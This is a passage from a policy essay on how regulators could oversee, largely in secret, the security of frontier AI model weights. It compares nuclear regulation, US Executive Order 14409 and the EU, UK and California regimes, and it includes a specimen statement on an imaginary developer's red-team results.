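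His statement was more convincing than the NSA's, mainly because it was more exact. He distinguished the discovery from the one people were confusing it with, and said he expected the threat to remain a matter for national security and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He is a named official with technical knowledge and he made these claims in front of reporters, so people will know whom to blame if one turns out to be false. The officials also backed their statements with advice that costs money to follow, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to new encryption faster.

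Other features should make people more careful. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had satisfied itself that it was valid. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA, but this third endorsement may not have added any evidence. The news was also useful to Whitehouse's agency, which wants organisations to replace their encryption on schedule. He said the discovery should end any suggestion that the deadlines were optional.

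A mathematical discovery is also unusually easy to vouch for. It is either valid or not, its validity doesn't change over time, and other researchers may find it themselves and expose any false claim about it. A verdict on a developer's security depends on judgment, goes out of date within months and may never be tested publicly, so the official who gives it needs to tell the public more about how they reached it.

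UCS suggested that a temporary panel read the secret and public versions of the NRC's annual report and publish a letter on whether the public one was fair. The panel would include a campaigner, a reporter, a state official, a congressional aide and someone from the nuclear industry, all cleared to see the protected details. A similar panel for AI could work quickly, because it would have only five short statements to compare with the evidence. A reporter might refuse to serve, because accepting government secrets would limit what he or she could write afterwards.

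### A specimen statement

A regulator could publish a statement like the one below, which describes an imaginary developer, Example AI. The regulator would use the same headings for every developer so that readers could compare them. It would withhold how the testers got in, which suppliers and machines were involved, and what the developer changed. The statement records a failure and a repair because readers would soon stop trusting statements that could report only good news.

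| Heading | Published text |
|---|---|
| Standard | SL3. The developer must be able to stop a criminal group of ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months, or one employee acting alone. |
| Scope | Every known copy of the weights of Example AI's three most capable models, including copies at cloud suppliers. We did not examine older models. |
| Who checked | Five cleared government inspectors, who chose which records to sample and which staff to interview. We chose and paid two outside teams to attack. The evidence meets AAL-2. |
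| Test dates | 1 February to 25 April 2027. Each team started with an ordinary employee's login and tried to remove a dummy file that had the same protection as the weights. |
| Verdict | Example AI did not meet SL3 in April, when one team removed the file. It has met SL3 since 28 May. We have not found it secure against a determined state. |
| Repair status | Example AI closed the route on 30 April, before our deadline. Both teams tried again from 3 to 28 May and failed. No serious fault from this test remains open. |
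| Expiry | 28 May 2028, or earlier if Example AI moves the weights to a new data centre, adds a cloud supplier or loosens a control that we relied on. We will announce an early expiry within five working days. |
| Publication | 1 July 2027, together with our statements on the four other developers. |

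## The powers and independence that secret oversight needs

A statement like the one about Example AI is only as good as the regulator that signs it. Readers cannot open the logs or question the testers, so they have to judge whether the regulator could have found out the truth and would have published it if it was awkward. A regulator in that position deserves trust only if it meets five conditions:

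1. It can compel access to whatever it needs to see.
2. It can punish a company that refuses or fails.
3. Its staff have the skill to understand what they find.
4. It is independent of the companies it inspects.
5. Other people with access to the same secrets inspect the regulator.

Overseers need the power to compel access because a company that shares material voluntarily can stop, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. Voluntary access can still lead to criticism, as it did when METR criticised Anthropic's risk report after reading material the company had chosen to hand over. Companies also overrate themselves when nobody checks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how American regulators enforce security rules, reports that the Pentagon let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors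 checked a sample in 2019, they found that some contractors had not set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Health regulators were similarly surprised when they began auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves.

The need for a power to punish is easier to doubt. European bank tests have no pass mark, and Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in general use penalties sparingly, mostly to get faults fixed. This shows only that the threat of a penalty is often enough. For decades the American electricity industry ran its own reliability standards without the power to enforce them, and some companies did not fully comply. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress made such standards enforceable.

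Overseers clearly need skill, but it is easy to underestimate the harm that unskilled ones can do. Some scanning tools used to check shops' card-payment systems missed known flaws, so businesses with serious security holes received certificates. Those businesses might have been more careful without a certificate.

Requiring complete independence from developers would be a mistake, because most people who understand model-weight security work for a developer or used to. Oversight is independent enough if nobody who writes the verdict could gain or lose money or a future job because of it.

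Under the last condition, somebody must also inspect the regulator's inspectors, but a few layers of inspection can be enough if each answers to different people. An auditor who works for Congress has no reason to protect an agency that works for the president, and voters can remove both Congress and the president.

Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee good oversight, because a regulator may choose to do less than the conditions allow. In April 2026, for example, the NRC decided to stop running mock attacks after 2028, even though it kept all its legal powers.

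### How the NRC measures up

The NRC has power over reactor operators because they cannot run a reactor without its licence, which it can modify, suspend or revoke. It can also fine an operator more than $300,000 per violation per day, though it usually proposes much less. After guards were caught sleeping at Peach Bottom in 2007, it proposed fining the operator $65,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in under two hours.

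Closing the same reactor would cost its owner about $960,000 a day in lost sales. In March 1987, the NRC also ordered both reactors at Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed shut for about two years. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be an order to stop training or selling a model until it had repaired a fault, which would matter more than a fine because the companies are so rich.

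The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 employees in 2024, and it borrows special forces soldiers to help plan its mock attacks. Its independence has been harder to secure. Until 1975 its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs because critics doubted that the commission could do both honestly, and it made the NRC the regulator. Five commissioners run the NRC, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The industry pays most of the agency's budget through compulsory fees. This is much safer than letting a company hire its own auditor, because an operator cannot switch to another regulator.

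The separation has not always held. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. In March workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal liner to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. Pressure can also come from the government. President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause, which gives the others a reason to worry about making decisions the president dislikes.

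The inspector general's report on Davis-Besse illustrates the fifth condition. The GAO has gone further and tested the NRC much as the NRC tests guards. In 2007 its investigators invented a company with little more than a telephone, a fax machine and a mailbox. Within 28 days, and without visiting, the NRC sent them a licence to buy radioactive material. They altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them enough for a small "dirty bomb". The NRC would probably never have learned of this weakness by reviewing its own paperwork. An AI regulator should expect similar tests, for instance from a congressional auditor who uses a forged clearance to ask for a developer's security plan.

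### Executive Order 14409

The main federal measure on frontier models is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Weeks before, he had called off the signing of an earlier version when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA and other agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public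 release as news reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order mostly addresses what models can do to other people's computers and does little to establish how well developers guard the weights. It covers models based on their hacking ability, regardless of how well they are guarded. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access to a developer's model. Those conditions matter because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns, a collection of sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract thieves.

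A presidential memorandum issued three days later comes closer to addressing theft. It requires the NSA and other national security bodies to work with industry on data centre security by sharing information, testing jointly and providing technical support. This help would be useful, but developers can decline it, and it is not an inspection.

Judged by the five conditions, the order does well on skill, since the NSA knows more about foreign hackers than any other candidate. But it doesn't compel developers to do anything, and it sets no penalty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves gaps if a large developer refuses to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It also notes that agencies must pay for the work out of existing budgets.

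The NSA is independent of the developers, but nobody outside government checks its judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models first. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from the developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

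As a promise to the industry, the order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from citing the order as authority for a licence. It doesn't limit their powers under other laws.

### Power without a rule

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with the company to strengthen their security before letting them return, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. It released the model generally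 on 9 July.

Lee (2026) drew this conclusion before the month was over, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues it more fully. The centre is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but it accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the president can now decide who may release which models, without a statute, a published standard or a way to challenge the decision in court. It imagines a government that names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other.

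Two companies in one month are weak evidence for a permanent system, but they show that the government can punish a developer severely when it wants to. It has no rule for when to do so. A developer threatened with informal punishment will probably give officials what they ask for, but outsiders cannot tell which fault the officials found, whether the company fixed it, or whether a rival with the same fault was punished less severely.

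### The framework that only companies have read

The government finished the voluntary framework that the order required by 1 August. On 4 August it showed the framework to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know little about it, mostly from unnamed people. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt.

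One reported part does concern the weights. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees may use it, and detailed logs must record who does. These rules are sensible, but a thief could wait until the review ends. It would also help to know whether anyone checks the logs.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that some material may be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Defenders also cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

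There is a fair case for hiding the benchmark, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, agreed in comments to The Daily Signal, but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Nuclear practice supports his view, since the NRC publishes its threat standard without the secret numbers and asks for comments before changing the text. A thief would gain nothing from learning which office reviews a model or how a developer can appeal. Although the framework changes, the government could publish a dated copy of each new version.

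Critics also say the secrecy helps large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its release around them, while a newcomer must guess whether its next model will be covered. The advantage may be modest for now, because many less advanced developers would probably fall outside the framework anyway, but it would grow if they caught up.

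In September more than 25 organisations of the left and right urged the White House to release its framework for testing AI models, saying it has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how the process works (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and got 132 pages, but the critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little.

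Congress's position is more worrying than the public's. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that Democratic members were still pressing the administration for answers in October. The NRC is not allowed to withhold Safeguards Information from the responsible committees. But the executive order contains no such guarantee, so the fifth condition depends on the goodwill of the people Congress is supposed to check.

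### A regulator that is also a customer

Overseers need independence from the government as well as from the companies, because the government may have its own dispute with one of them. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

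Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon. If its inspectors had found an unrepaired fault in Anthropic's network during the lawsuit, the Pentagon's lawyers would have wanted to use it, and Anthropic's lawyers would have advised the company to show the inspectors as little as possible. Anthropic would have had good reason to be afraid even if it was wrong about the contract.

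A customer and an inspector may also disagree about what good security is. To prevent theft, a developer should make sure that nobody outside the company can copy or alter its models. A military customer may dislike this because it leaves the supplier in control, so an inspector employed by that customer could be tempted to mark a strong defence as a fault.

A government that depends on a product can also be too lenient with its developer. The June memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that had just built its work around a model would be reluctant to announce that the model's weights were poorly protected, or to order the developer to switch it off.

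Congress dealt with this problem in nuclear power by taking regulation away from the body that promoted reactors. For AI, it could assign oversight of weight security to a separate agency that borrows NSA staff but reports to its own commissioners. The law should also forbid the agency from sharing the faults it finds in a developer's security with officials who buy models or are fighting that developer in court. This rule would need an exception for dangers to the government's own systems, since a military customer needs to know if a foreign state may have tampered with the model it relies on.

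### California, Europe and Britain

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would bring in that much in less than 11 minutes. The attorney general can also demand documents in an investigation, but the law does not provide for inspectors to check a developer's defences before something goes wrong, so the office would usually have to wait for a whistleblower or a leak.

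The European Union has the strongest written powers. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, and it can now order a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the imaginary company.

These powers suit model testing better than the inspection of defences. The Act gives the Commission access to a model through its software interface or other technical means, including source code, but does not explicitly grant a right to enter a data centre in Texas. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on matters other than frontier models. It is also part of the Commission, which is trying to attract AI investment to Europe.

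Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but developers can legally refuse it access. It is part of the government department responsible for encouraging the AI industry, and ministers have signed cooperation agreements with the companies it tests.

| Regulator | Can it compel access to security details? | Can it punish? | Skill | Independence | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
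| NRC, for reactors | Yes, as a condition of the licence | Fines, orders, loss of licence | High, though it plans to do less testing | Separate agency, but the president has dismissed a commissioner | Inspector general, GAO, Congress, courts |
| US federal bodies, for AI | No; developers volunteer | Not under the order; export controls in practice | High at the NSA | The NSA belongs to a large customer | The same bodies, but some in Congress are still asking for the framework |
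| California | Only in an investigation | Up to $1 million per violation | No dedicated inspectors | Good | Legislature, courts |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, yes; buildings, doubtful | Up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market | Growing, with outside experts | Part of a body that promotes AI | Parliament, auditors, courts |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | High | Part of a department that promotes AI | Parliament, National Audit Office |

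No AI regulator discussed here meets all five conditions. Britain's gap may be the easiest to close, because it needs a law, and Parliament can pass one faster than the EU or California can train a hundred specialists. But most frontier developers are American, so the US federal government's lack of power matters most. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued after the summer's hacking incidents that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

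### Four options and their price

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical plants, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services and two kinds of defence contractor. (They count seven regimes but list eight.) Each has, at least to some extent, four elements: leadership with the capacity to run it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. When one element is weak, more companies fail to comply. The health regulator, for example, lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints rose sharply.

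Mitch and colleagues then sketch four options for AI. The ratings are their own judgment, and they could not find enough public data to establish which existing regime produces the best security.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Congress makes security rules compulsory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
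| Approval for federal use | Developers must meet the rules to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules for members who choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | The government shares intelligence, testers and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

Executive Order 14409 is closest to voluntary cooperation. Making security a condition of federal contracts would be quicker than passing a law, but the government would then be both customer and regulator, and a developer that had fallen out with the Pentagon could stop bidding to avoid the requirements.

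Compulsory standards come closest to meeting the five conditions. In the study's version, an institute in the Commerce Department would run inspections and use NSA or other government hackers to test developers' defences. The penalty for a critical violation would be $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day, up to a suggested cap of 2% of annual revenue. The imaginary developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would reach its cap of $1 billion after 198 days. That might be cheaper than rebuilding a network, so the institute's power to halt training or deployment until the developer repairs the fault matters more than the penalty.

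The case for lighter regulation deserves more respect than it often gets. Developers already want to keep their weights from rivals, and nobody has yet shown that a stolen model caused a catastrophe. Rules also become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security did not revise its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, during which some plants found it no longer applied to them. Strict rules can also lead firms to focus on meeting requirements rather than improving security, and they burden small firms most. Some start-ups avoid defence work because they cannot afford to comply.

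If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of the $50 billion developer's revenue but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. The study therefore sorts developers into three tiers by how much computing power they use in training. The top tier faces regular audits and test attacks by government hackers, the middle tier has yearly audits, and the lowest tier certifies its own compliance. This would spare most start-ups the cost of an audit, but it would also exempt a small company that learned to train a dangerous model with little computing power.

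Delay is a better objection, but inspecting weight security doesn't need to delay a release. The UK institute estimated that freely downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, so a 30-day wait for testing before release uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. Security inspectors can examine the network while the developer is training or selling the model, and cause a delay only if they find a serious fault. The weights need protecting from the day they exist, so an inspection timed to the release would come too late.

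Some security measures would still slow research, perhaps to China's benefit, but a theft could give China the finished model. Compulsory inspection is probably justified for the few developers whose weights a foreign state would most like to have. The government could offer other developers help without requiring inspection.

### When an industry inspects itself

If Congress does not act, developers could try inspecting each other. Nuclear operators have done this since 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. An insurer that the operators jointly own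 also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs the operator money.

INPO mostly reviews safe operation and leaves oversight of the guards to the NRC, but its method would suit secret security findings. Engineers may speak more frankly to colleagues than to a regulator who can fine their employer. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the secrecy, ruling that the NRC could refuse to release INPO reports it had received voluntarily.

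Nuclear plant operators had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Few of them competed for customers at the time, and another accident anywhere might have closed every plant in the country. Federal law also requires all the operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers compete fiercely, and one might gain customers from another's security failure. Few would want a competitor's engineers studying their networks. A law that made every frontier developer pay part of the damage from any stolen model would give them a stronger interest in each other's security, although it would be hard to prove which damage a stolen model had caused.

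INPO also works better with a strong regulator behind it. Its reviewers criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but management did little in response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors to close. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the company's leadership, and within months the president had resigned and the chairman had retired.
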